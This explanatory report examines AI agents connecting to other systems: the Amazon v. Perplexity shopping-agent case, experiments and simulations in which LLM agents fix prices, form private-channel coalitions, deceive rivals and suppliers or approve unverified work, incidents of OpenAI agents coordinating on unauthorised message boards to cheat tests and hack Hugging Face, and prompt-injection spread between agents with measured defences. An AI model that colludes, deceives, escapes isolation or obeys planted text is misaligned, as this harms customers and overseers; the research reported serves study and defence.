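An agent that can read any format still needs permission to use another system, including any password the system requires. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project reported that the developers it had spoken to over the past year spent most of their integration time on authorisation, which means establishing what an agent may do and on whose behalf.

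Payment is a similar obstacle. The wholesaler may accept orders only from businesses with a trade account, and it will want proof that the merchant authorised the agent to spend the money. In September 2025 Google announced a protocol for this purpose, in which a buyer digitally signs a statement of what an agent may purchase. The signature helps establish who owes the money, but the wholesaler still has to decide whether to give the merchant credit.

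Companies can also block agents. Marro and Torr describe a defence by the internet company Cloudflare that leads suspected bots through a maze of nonsense decoy pages. But a website has to recognise an agent before it can block it, and recognition became the central issue in a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

#### Amazon and Perplexity

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a customer asks for a product from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the shop's pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon did not have to provide an interface for this. Before the release, it had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its shop.

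Browsers normally identify themselves to a website with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon blocked the Assistant.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out while the case continued, but a federal appeals court cancelled that order on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The law applies to a person or company, and Smith described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person". Perplexity's servers never communicated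 directly with Amazon's. The court therefore concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Smith added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so customers could keep using the Assistant. The lawsuit has returned to the district court.

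The ruling does not establish a general right to send an agent to any website. The court did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws for what the Assistant does, or whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as accessing a website. Smith also noted that Amazon could still restrict access through its terms of service. *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, adds that website owners may succeed with claims based on contract, copyright or tort (civil wrongs). Amazon may be reluctant to enforce its terms of service, though, because that would mean acting against its own customers.

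Amazon said it was protecting customers from security risks, but the court found its evidence limited. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. Amazon also had a commercial motive for keeping agents out, since they bypass advertisements and sponsored listings. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue at roughly $68.6 billion.

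#### Whom these barriers stop

Passwords, bot blocking and access laws work when at least one side wants to refuse access. They can protect the merchant's accounts system from a stranger's agent, and they may keep the fraudster in the earlier table from sending small false invoices. They don't stop two wholesalers that both want to fix prices from connecting their systems, because each can give the other's agent an account. The remaining deterrents for those firms are competition law and the risk that someone will report them.

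The barriers also do little to prevent coordination between pricing programs that only read each other's public prices. A shop could require customers to log in before they see a price, but it would lose some customers to rivals that don't require a login.

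## Do AI agents collude more when they can talk freely?

Suppose two plumbing wholesalers each let an agent set the price of brass valves, and researchers change only what the agents can send each other. In one version, the agents see only each other's public price lists. In another, they can also exchange messages with fields for an item code, a quantity and a delivery date. In a third, they can write freely in English. If fixed formats limit collusion, prices should be higher when the agents can write in English than when they can only fill in the fields.

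The main experiments suggest that AI agents try to coordinate more when they can talk, but the effect on prices is less certain. The choice of model and the wording of the instructions seem to matter at least as much as the communication channel. Researchers have compared agents that cannot communicate with agents that can exchange free text, and one free-text channel with two, but the main experiments do not test a fixed format on its own.

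### Sellers with and without messages

In 2024 the economists Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models could see past prices but not write to each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models kept prices 30 to 40 percent above the competitive level. Those models are long out of date, but the experiment showed that language models, like the simpler pricing programs before them, can keep prices high without exchanging messages.

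Agrawal and colleagues tested the effect of letting sellers message each other in a simulated market. Five sellers and five buyers, all AI agents using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each agent could trade one lot per round. A lot cost a seller 80 dollars and was worth 100 dollars to a buyer, so the researchers took the midpoint, 90 dollars, as the competitive price. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. In another ten, sellers could not send messages. The instructions told sellers to secure the highest profit for their company and did not mention collusion.

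Another language model read the sellers' reasoning, but not their messages, and scored it from 1 to 4 for signs of coordination. Sellers that could exchange messages scored higher. Their average asking price stayed above 90 dollars, and their asking prices converged during the session. Sellers that couldn't exchange messages still showed some inclination to coordinate, but after the first ten rounds they no longer asked for more than the competitive price.

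The table gives the prices at which sales took place, along with three variations that Agrawal and colleagues added later. The last column gives a rough estimate of how many of the 150 possible sales the sellers made, calculated by dividing their total profit by their average profit per lot.

| Conditions for sellers | Average sale price (dollars) | Sellers' total profit (dollars) | Approximate sales |
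|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 | 79 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 | 43 |
| Messages, with a monitor | 86.24 | 365 | 58 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | 96.26 | 378 | 23 |
| Messages, with both | 96.16 | 450 | 28 |

The average price was 2.81 dollars higher when sellers could exchange messages. With only ten sessions with messages and ten without, the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 6 dollars. Agrawal and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Wu, Peng and others also found higher prices when sellers could communicate, which makes a real effect more likely.

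Collusion can harm buyers even when it doesn't raise sellers' profits. When the sellers could talk, they held out for higher prices, made far fewer sales and earned less overall, although profits in the silent sessions varied so much that this loss may be due to chance. Buyers fared worse. On the same rough figures, their total gains fell from about 980 dollars a session to about 410, mostly because they bought fewer lots.

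### What a restricted channel did

The monitored sessions come closest to testing a restricted channel. A separate AI agent read the sellers' messages each round and scored them for collusion. The sellers knew this and had been warned in their instructions that they could lose their trading licence for colluding. If the monitor gave the highest score, the sellers received a second warning and could send no more than five characters per message for the rest of the session.

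The average price fell to 86.24 dollars, but the shorter messages probably do not explain the whole fall. The price was lower than in the sessions with no messages, and limiting sellers to short messages is unlikely to hinder collusion more than preventing them from sending any. The warnings, which sellers in the no-message sessions never received, are a more likely cause, although the difference between those two prices is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

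Five characters are also a generous allowance, enough to write "92.50". Unicode has roughly 150,000 characters, so a free choice of five can carry about 86 bits, compared with 10 bits for the last three digits of a bid in the American spectrum auctions. After the limit took effect, sellers often kept trying to coordinate with single symbols, such as an arrow pointing down. Other researchers have shown that language models can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

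A format for real business could be much more restrictive. For example, a field in which a wholesaler reports only whether an item is in stock carries one bit. To test such a format, researchers would have to impose it from the first round, without a monitor or threats, and run many more sessions. If a fixed format removed half of the price increase that Agrawal and colleagues measured, researchers would need about a hundred sessions of each kind to detect the effect reliably.

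### A private channel inside a team

Agents can also collude when they are supposed to be working together. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a team of agents shares one goal. In one task, agents acting for software engineers divide up a list of jobs. Each agent knows its own skills and workload, and the team scores well if it completes many important jobs with little effort. Two agents could collude by claiming the jobs that suit them and leaving their colleagues with the ones that take more effort.

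All the agents could write freely on a public channel. The researchers also gave two of them a private channel, without suggesting a use for it, and compared the results with those of teams that had only the public one. They tested 19 models on ten randomly generated set-ups, running each twice. To measure actions, they calculated how far each agent's result fell short of the best it could have achieved given the others' choices. The pair had an advantage if its average shortfall was smaller than its colleagues'. To measure talk, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

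The private channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of the 19 models. That count is weak evidence by itself, because if each model's result were a coin toss, 11 or more would show an increase about a third of the time. The rating of the conversations rose by a point or more in only two models. In another set of runs, the researchers instructed the pair to maximise its own combined reward. The advantage then increased in 15 models, and 15 or more would do so by chance about 1 percent of the time. The rating also rose by a point or more in 15 models.

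Even the teams without a private channel could write freely in public, so this experiment does not compare free text with a fixed format. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. Some of the pair's advantage may have been innocent, since two agents who coordinate their tasks may do better than the rest simply because they are better informed. In one message from a pair without special instructions, an agent tells its partner which task it has chosen and suggests that the partner take another to avoid duplicates.

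The agents' conversations were a poor guide to their actions. Nakamura and colleagues found many cases of "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude and then made ordinary choices. Across the 19 models, the rating of the conversations correlated negatively with the pair's advantage (−0.24 without the special instruction and −0.14 with it), but the correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

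Agents also need the power to carry out a plan. In a simulated hospital system, the researchers told some agents to benefit themselves without lowering the team's total score. Groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies got nearly the best results possible for them. Groups made up only of departments in one hospital could also talk privately but fell well short, because they had fewer useful actions available.

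### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has let agents talk freely and set their own prices. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, each trying to make as much money as it can. They can email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

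Several models have used email to fix prices. Futurism describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with its competitors. After the agents agreed in words, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and Claude congratulated itself that its "pricing coordination worked", according to Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

Other agreements soon collapsed. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one game, in which the agents bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

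A machine can make more money by breaking a price agreement. Suppose three machines sell bottles that cost them 1.50 dollars each, and customers buy 300 a day from whichever machine is cheapest. If all three charge 2.15 dollars and share the customers equally, each makes a profit of 65 dollars a day. If one charges 2.14 while the others stay at 2.15, it sells all 300 bottles and makes 192 dollars. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 once dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not mention it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it.

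Talking may still have raised prices despite these betrayals. Customers may have paid more while an agreement lasted, and even 2.14 dollars may be more than the machines would have charged if their operators had never communicated. Testing this would require games with the same models and no email. The games so far are better suited to comparing models, because agents in the Arena can email one another whichever models are playing.

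Models differ greatly in how much they collude. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that its successor, Claude Fable 5, was the only model to start price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude.

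Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. In the September results, its successor Opus 5.5 played four games against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and none of the three colluded, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). An agent cannot form a cartel alone, so the change of rivals might explain part of the difference. But Opus 5.5 also considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, which suggests that the model itself had changed. It still lied to suppliers about what their competitors charged, so it was not generally honest.

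Letting agents talk freely is not enough to produce a cartel, and an agent that refuses to join one may still not price competitively. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes Fable 5 answering a cartel invitation with "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices" while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, which it could have done without email.

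### Instructions, shared models and incentives

In the metal market, instructions raised prices more than messages did. Agrawal and colleagues added a note from the chief executive saying that the company was tracking each seller's average price and would decommission any seller that did not maintain healthy margins. The average price rose from $90.52 to $96.26, about twice the increase that came from allowing messages. With the note in place, the monitor made almost no difference. Some of this increase may not be collusion, because an agent under such pressure has reason to refuse a low price whatever the other sellers do.

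Instructions can also change how agents behave when they cannot exchange messages. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, simulated two firms that each used Google's Gemini to decide how much of two products to make. The agents saw past prices and quantities. The aggressive instructions were to "dominate the market" and outperform the other firm, while the milder ones were to make efficient decisions. With the milder instructions, each firm specialised in a different product after two rounds, so it had no competitor. With the aggressive instructions, the firms took five rounds to specialise even partly.

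Jain and Kiran conclude that harmless-sounding business language can speed up collusion. Their evidence is thin, because they describe only one ten-round simulation for each set of instructions and do not report repeating them. Specialising may also be efficient if each firm can make one product more cheaply. Still, the agents divided a market without sending any messages, which illustrates a difficulty with relying on message restrictions to prevent collusion.

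Agents might also coordinate because they use the same model and tend to reason alike. Agrawal and colleagues compared groups of sellers that all used GPT-4.1, groups that all used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and groups that mixed the two. Average prices were $91.44 for the GPT-4.1 groups, $88.63 for the Claude groups and $89.37 for the mixed groups. Mixed groups did not charge less than Claude groups, which suggests that the particular model mattered more than whether all the sellers shared it. The vending cartels also suggest that agents can collude without sharing a model, because they included models from competing companies.

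Incentives can start collusion that then continues without them. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), two agents check each other's work under a rule they cannot satisfy, and the reward favours approving the work. The agents come to approve work that neither has verified. Cahyono then saved each pair's history, changed one condition and let the agents continue. The experiment used three recent small models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google.

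When Cahyono told the agents that the reward had stopped, pairs kept accepting unverified work, and a penalty had no significant effect. Replacing one member with a new agent ended the pair's collusion, but the remaining member still accepted some unverified work. If the reward was still available, the new pair also began to collude, even when the newcomer used a different model. Erasing all of the agents' memory ended the collusion in every case, but erasing part of it often did not.

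A regulator or company that removes a channel after agents have begun to collude may therefore be too late if the agents remember what they agreed. But Cahyono's task involves approving work, not setting prices, and simpler pricing programs did stop colluding when they met a new rival.

### From simulations to real systems

Most of these agents were told to make as much money as possible. In the auctions in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, for example, each agent's only goal was to maximise its profit, and every model tested used a messaging channel to agree on minimum prices. Critics can reasonably object that such experiments invite the behaviour they find, but a real company might also tell an agent to maximise profit, and few companies would think to add that it must not fix prices.

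A better objection is that simulated agents cannot be fined and may suspect that the market is not real. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before pursuing it under another name. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed price floors. Neither case shows whether the models would have behaved better or worse with real customers.

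The vending and auction cartels formed in simulations, but AI agents have also coordinated without permission on real computer systems. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board. They were supposed to be working in separate, closed-off environments, but they cooperated on ways to cheat in a test of hacking skills.

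*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 2026) reports a second case, on a little-used public wiki with about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had to look up information on the internet within a time limit, and were supposed to be able to read web pages but not write on them. But they used the wiki to ask one another for answers, pool their results and share ways around their restrictions. The investigators could see the posts but not the agents' reasoning, and they describe their analysis as preliminary.

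Both cases support the concern that agents will use free text for forbidden coordination. They are weaker evidence about cartels because the agents were not competing for the same customers. An agent loses nothing by sharing an answer, while a wholesaler that keeps its price high loses sales whenever a rival cheats. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) similarly reports that agents easily teamed up to get around their safety restrictions when the company Emergence AI ran eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats.

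The message boards also cast doubt on blocking communication as a safeguard. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart, but they communicated through systems they could access for other reasons. Incompatible formats would have done little to stop them, because agents can communicate anywhere one can leave text for another to read.

### What free communication is good for

Agents that can talk freely can also do more useful work together. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) credits swarms of a thousand agents with recently solving hundreds of open mathematical problems. In one of its own experiments, 50 agents using GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in Minecraft trying to build a thriving civilisation. They sent about 5,900 messages, wrote rules and kept a ledger of food rations. Nobody had given them a format for ration records or permits, and a designer would have struggled to anticipate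 every message they needed.

The agents talked to each other but were not successful. They cut down almost every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds, then spent much of the game rationing food in crowded shelters. The experiment had no comparison group that could not exchange messages, so it is unclear how much the messages helped.

Restricting communication might even encourage collusion in some cases. In Cahyono's task, the agents began approving each other's work unchecked because a faulty channel made it impossible to follow the rule. Once Cahyono repaired the channel, agents that had been colluding immediately rejected faulty work as reliably as new agents did. A fixed format that leaves out information agents need for an honest check could create the same problem.

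Open communication may have another benefit. Nakamura and colleagues found that their teams were less susceptible to collusion through a private channel when all agents could communicate directly with each other than when messages had to follow a more limited network.

A test of fixed formats should therefore measure both how well agents do their legitimate work and how much they collude. The team tasks in *COLOSSEUM* would suit this, because older algorithms for the same kind of problem already exchange only numbers, such as a value for each option. Researchers could limit language models to exchanging the same numbers, then compare the team's score and the pair's advantage with those from free text.

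## Can one message now spread through many different agents?

One message can in principle spread through many different agents, because agents from different makers all accept instructions in ordinary language. Researchers have made malicious text pass from agent to agent in test systems. Most of the flaws that companies have fixed in real products are narrower, and let an attacker reach one server or one agent with too much access.

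### Text as a common instruction format

A conventional program is supposed to keep commands and data apart. When the wholesaler's stock system reads "400" in a quantity field, it treats this as a number, and nothing a customer types there should become a command. Programmers sometimes fail to enforce this separation. In SQL injection, an attack known since the 1990s, someone types part of a database command into a form and the software runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by having the software send the command and the customer's text to the database separately.

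A language model has no equally firm separation. The developer's rules, the user's request and the pages the agent has read all reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts priority, but the model can still misjudge which ones to obey. In *AI agents as attack pivots*, the security consultant Christian Schneider (2026) calls this a "shared instruction-data channel". He argues that it lets an attacker cross between isolated systems without a stolen password or a new network connection, because an agent already has access to both systems.

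The Morris worm had to carry a separate copy of itself for each type of computer, but an English sentence can affect any model that reads English. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to find strings of text that got past their safety training. The same strings often worked on models from OpenAI and Google, but only about 2 percent of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2.

Models that can follow unfamiliar documentation don't need adapters, but the same ability creates this weakness because it also lets them follow unfamiliar instructions. *The Agentic Kill Chain*, by Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, describes a shift from "semantics-in-data", where a message's format fixes its meaning, to "semantics-in-model", where a model works out the meaning. MCP relies on models reading each service's documentation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The risks in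 the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (2025).

### From a web page to a payment

Suppose the builders' merchant has a research agent that summarises suppliers' websites and a purchasing agent that can pay them. An attacker posts a product review containing text that looks like guidance for AI agents. The research agent reads the review and treats the guidance as part of its task. In its summary, it recommends an unfamiliar supplier and says the merchant has already approved it. The purchasing agent receives the summary and places an order.

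The purchasing agent never read the review. Its maker may have trained it to ignore instructions on web pages, but this message came from another of the merchant's own agents. Antipov (*ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, 2026) points out that a receiving agent may check such a message less strictly than one from outside. Jing, Hu and colleagues (*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, 2026) argue that a message between agents should remain "a bounded contribution rather than an unverified control signal".

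An attack can spread from one agent to another even if the attacker's words do not. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks whether work complies with regulations. The agent reads a planted instruction to approve everything and sends its approval to a coordinating agent, which passes it on without checking again. A fixed format between the two agents would block the attacker's sentences but let the false approval through, because an approval needs only one bit and would fit even the strictest format.

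For text to keep spreading like a worm, each agent must also pass on the instruction itself. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) demonstrated this. According to Jing and colleagues, one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others during ordinary cooperation. The models of that time are long out of date, so the experiment is now mainly evidence that the mechanism exists.

### A test with six agents

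Paul and Nandy measured how often attacks using planted text succeeded against a system of six agents that analysed companies' financial filings. One agent coordinated the work, and the others retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. All six had written instructions to reject unauthorised requests. The researchers tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

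The table gives the success rates with the written instructions alone, and then with each of four defences added.

| Defence | Text in the user's request | Text in tool results | Text from another agent | Attacks on the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks at agent boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
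| Limited permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

A cryptographic signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. In this system, each message between agents carried a signature and a record of which agent wrote it, for which task, and who had contributed earlier. Agents set aside any unsigned message. Attacks through other agents then fell from 31 percent to 2.8 percent, although agents could still write anything in their messages.

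The boundary checks restricted format. They compared each message with an expected structure, limited its length and used a small model to look for instructions among the data. Attacks through tool results fell from 43 percent to 9.5 percent, but attacks through other agents stayed at 31 percent. Paul and Nandy did not test the three checks separately, so it is unclear how much the structure check contributed to the fall.

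Two of the attacks exploited format in other ways. One added a field containing instructions to a tool's results, and it worked in 38 percent of attempts. A conventional adapter would usually have ignored or rejected the extra field. The other used an agent's message that imitated the layout of an official system message, and it worked in 34 percent of attempts. The receiving agent had judged the sender's authority by the message's appearance, a mistake that signatures are designed to prevent.

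The baseline rates probably overstate the danger from today's models. The researchers used three models from 2024, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They reported only the highest result for each attack, so the study also doesn't show how often one text worked on all three.

These drops may overstate the protection. The researchers revised failed texts to get past the written instructions, but tested the new defences with a fixed set of texts. A real attacker would adapt to the new defences too. Paul and Nandy cite a review of 78 studies in which adaptive attackers beat leading defences more than 85 percent of the time.

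The exact figures are also questionable, so the large differences between defences are more informative. Four kinds of attack with 50 texts each make 200 attempts, so a success rate of 2.8 percent would mean 5.6 successes, which is impossible. The paper gives an overall success rate of 4.2 percent with all four defences, but the rates in its table average about 3.2 percent.

### When does a message keep spreading?

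A message can spread without fooling every agent. If each compromised agent writes to five others that have not yet seen the message, and each recipient has a 31 percent chance of obeying it and passing it on, each compromised agent leads to 1.55 more on average (5 × 0.31). Starting from one agent, the tenth round compromises about 80 more. If the chance is only 2.8 percent, each compromised agent leads to 0.14 more on average, and the message soon dies out.

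A message tends to keep spreading if an agent's number of contacts multiplied by the probability of the message spreading to each one is above one. That takes four contacts at a probability of 31 percent and 36 at 2.8 percent. A defence can therefore stop an outbreak even if it occasionally fails, but it protects less as agents gain more contacts.

The example's percentages come from a test that measured whether agents stepped outside their roles, not whether they passed the text on. The example also treats each agent's response as independent. But text that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead other copies, so an outbreak among identical agents would likely either fail early or reach nearly all of them. Mixing models from several makers would help for the same reason that mixing operating systems can.

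Jing and colleagues stress that spread also depends on which agents can contact each other and whether they share a memory. If the merchant's research agent saves a planted instruction in shared notes, another agent may act on it weeks later, after the original review has disappeared. Restarting the affected agent would not help unless someone also removed the instruction from the notes.

Reid and colleagues found that few organisations were deliberately connecting their agents in 2026, so most agents probably have few contacts outside their own company. They would have more if agents were easier to connect.

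### What the 2026 disclosures found

*Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a May preprint by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, defines its title term as an attack that enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between components and gains abilities available only through another. For example, planted text might reach the merchant's research agent through MCP, and the agent could then use A2A to delegate a harmful task to the purchasing agent. Each protocol may work as designed, but its designers assumed that it would operate alone.

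In October, Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers after he reported it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, names them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Mohiuddin also said that five US federal servers still had unresolved findings, including one that handles veterans' claims.

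The flaw is called server-side request forgery. An agent gives a server a web address, and the server fetches the page without checking where the address leads. A server meant to fetch valve catalogues could then fetch a file from the company's internal payroll system, which outsiders cannot reach directly. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the official US record of Google's flaw, lists "a malicious data-driven prompt" among its possible triggers. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 for severity, and its fix restricts which addresses the server may contact.

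Each of the five fixes repaired a server that an agent could misuse. None of them is evidence of a message spreading through several agents in the real world, although Antipov reported the disclosures under a Russian headline that said AI agents had learned to infect one another. The flaw is also older than AI agents. In 2019 an intruder used it to obtain records of about 100 million people from the American bank Capital One.

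Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams that shared no code or owner would all make this mistake, and he regards the five cases as confirmation. They are good evidence that the mistake is widespread, but calculating its rate would require knowing how many servers he examined without finding it. JPMorgan's case suggests that the mistake is avoidable. According to Stanciuc, one of the bank's two document-fetching tools checked addresses against an approved list, while the other fetched any address it received.

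Other demonstrations come closer to one agent misleading another. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a malicious agent could slip instructions into an ongoing A2A conversation. A2A lets agents remember recent exchanges, so the attacker can hide the instructions among ordinary requests and replies.

*Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP* describes how one malicious server captured data from other servers connected to the same agent. The malicious server offered a tool that secretly recorded data, and the agent chose to call it in 90.7 percent of 360 interactions. In the banking tests, the server captured every operation the agent performed through other servers. The agent carried information from one server to another, so the servers did not have to exchange data directly or share a format.

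In August 2026 Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged stole secrets from the makers' own code repositories while the agents ran on default settings. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that the Anthropic attack began with text in a public bug report, and attributes the shared exposure to similar default settings. The research is strong evidence that the three makers' agents share a weakness, but weaker evidence that one message could exploit them all.

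### Better models and narrower permissions

Models have become harder to mislead. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an attacker who kept adapting succeeded about 1 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser, and warned that this was still a meaningful risk. At that rate, planted text on a page read by 10,000 such agents would mislead about 100 of them. Anthropic tested text on web pages, so the result does not show how well a model resists a misleading message from another agent.

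What a misled agent can do depends on its permissions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, notes that choices about memory, access to tools and delegation can contain or amplify these weaknesses. If the merchant's bank lets the purchasing agent pay only suppliers that a person has approved, the planted review cannot make the agent pay a stranger, but it could still make it order the wrong valves from an approved supplier. In the six-agent test, limited permissions stopped every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool, but attacks through tool results still succeeded 34 percent of the time.

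The Concept virus showed that harm could spread through a shared format before language models existed. Ordinary text differs from such formats mainly in its reach, since nearly every agent reads it and nearly every website, email and document contains it.

### Is proof of origin the missing safeguard?

When two firms paid for an adapter, it limited what could pass between their systems, and each firm knew who was at the other end. An agent that accepts plain text from anyone has neither protection. Signatures can identify the sender while still letting agents use plain text, which may explain why they worked so well against messages between agents in the six-agent test. If so, some of the protection that people attribute to incompatible formats came from knowing the sender.

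A signature still doesn't guarantee that an honest sender's message is true. Paul and Nandy explain the fall to 2.8 percent by saying that planted instructions cannot forge a signature. But the merchant's research agent has its own key, and it would normally sign the summary that the planted review had distorted. The signature would correctly identify the research agent as the sender, but the purchasing agent would still receive a distorted summary.

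A record of earlier contributors is more useful here. If the software records that a summary draws on a public review, it can require a person's approval before the purchasing agent acts on the summary. The software has to add this record itself, because a misled model might leave it out. But a summary blends its sources, so one review could make every recommendation in it suspect. A merchant that wants agents to compare suppliers online would then have to approve most orders by hand.

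Checking the content also produces false alarms. Paul and Nandy found that their boundary checks flagged 2.3 percent of harmless material. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 30 percent of jobs with 15 messages would contain at least one false alarm. Signing added only 3 milliseconds per message. Designs such as CaMeL go further and keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions.

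Like passwords, proof of origin would not stop two wholesalers that both want to fix prices. But it might make them easier to catch, since a signature links a proposal to the company whose agent sent it.

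## Is plain language easier or harder to monitor than a fixed format?

A signature shows which company's agent proposed a minimum price, but a person or program monitoring the messages still has to notice the proposal. How easy that is depends partly on the format of the messages.

Suppose the wholesaler accepts orders only as records with an item code, a number of boxes and a delivery date. A short program can check that the code is in the catalogue, that the quantity is between 1 and 500 and that the date falls within the next 90 days. It can check every record with very little computation, and it always gives the same answer for the same record. No set of rules can cover everything an agent might mean in English. A filter for the phrase "minimum price" would miss "let's both stay above nine euros", and it would flag a customer asking about the minimum price for free delivery.

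But people can read English, so a clerk who saw the remark about nine euros would probably notice the problem at once. A record such as "40-117, 34, 0503" can pass every check and still mean nothing to the same clerk. Similarly, the American airlines' footnote codes were valid entries that almost no outsider could understand.

### Mistakes and vague answers

Fixed fields help expose honest mistakes. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that leaves out the departure airport and seat class. The booking agent assumes its usual defaults for both and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had used a form, the booking agent would have found two blank fields and asked about them.

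Reid and colleagues also recommend logging both the message and what each agent took it to mean. An investigator can then find where a misreading began.

Vague wording makes a message hard to interpret even when no information is missing. Rajagopal, Mendes and Rabinovich give three examples in *From Black Box to Data Contract*. An agent that writes "I think this might need escalation" is stuck, one that writes "I'd suggest considering escalation" is making an optional suggestion, and one that writes "I've completed this, should I escalate?" has finished. Developers often use a second language model to tell these messages apart, and that model can make mistakes too.

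Their alternative is a message with a fixed status field and free content. Ordinary code sets the status to one of six values, such as "completed" or "needsHumanDecision". If the model reports a confidence below 0.5, the code sends the task to a person, whatever else the model has written. Rajagopal and colleagues have not yet tested the design against ordinary text. They acknowledge that the same request might produce a confidence of 0.45 on one run and 0.52 on the next, so that only the first would reach a person. Someone or something must still read the free content.

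### Nine bits and a thousand

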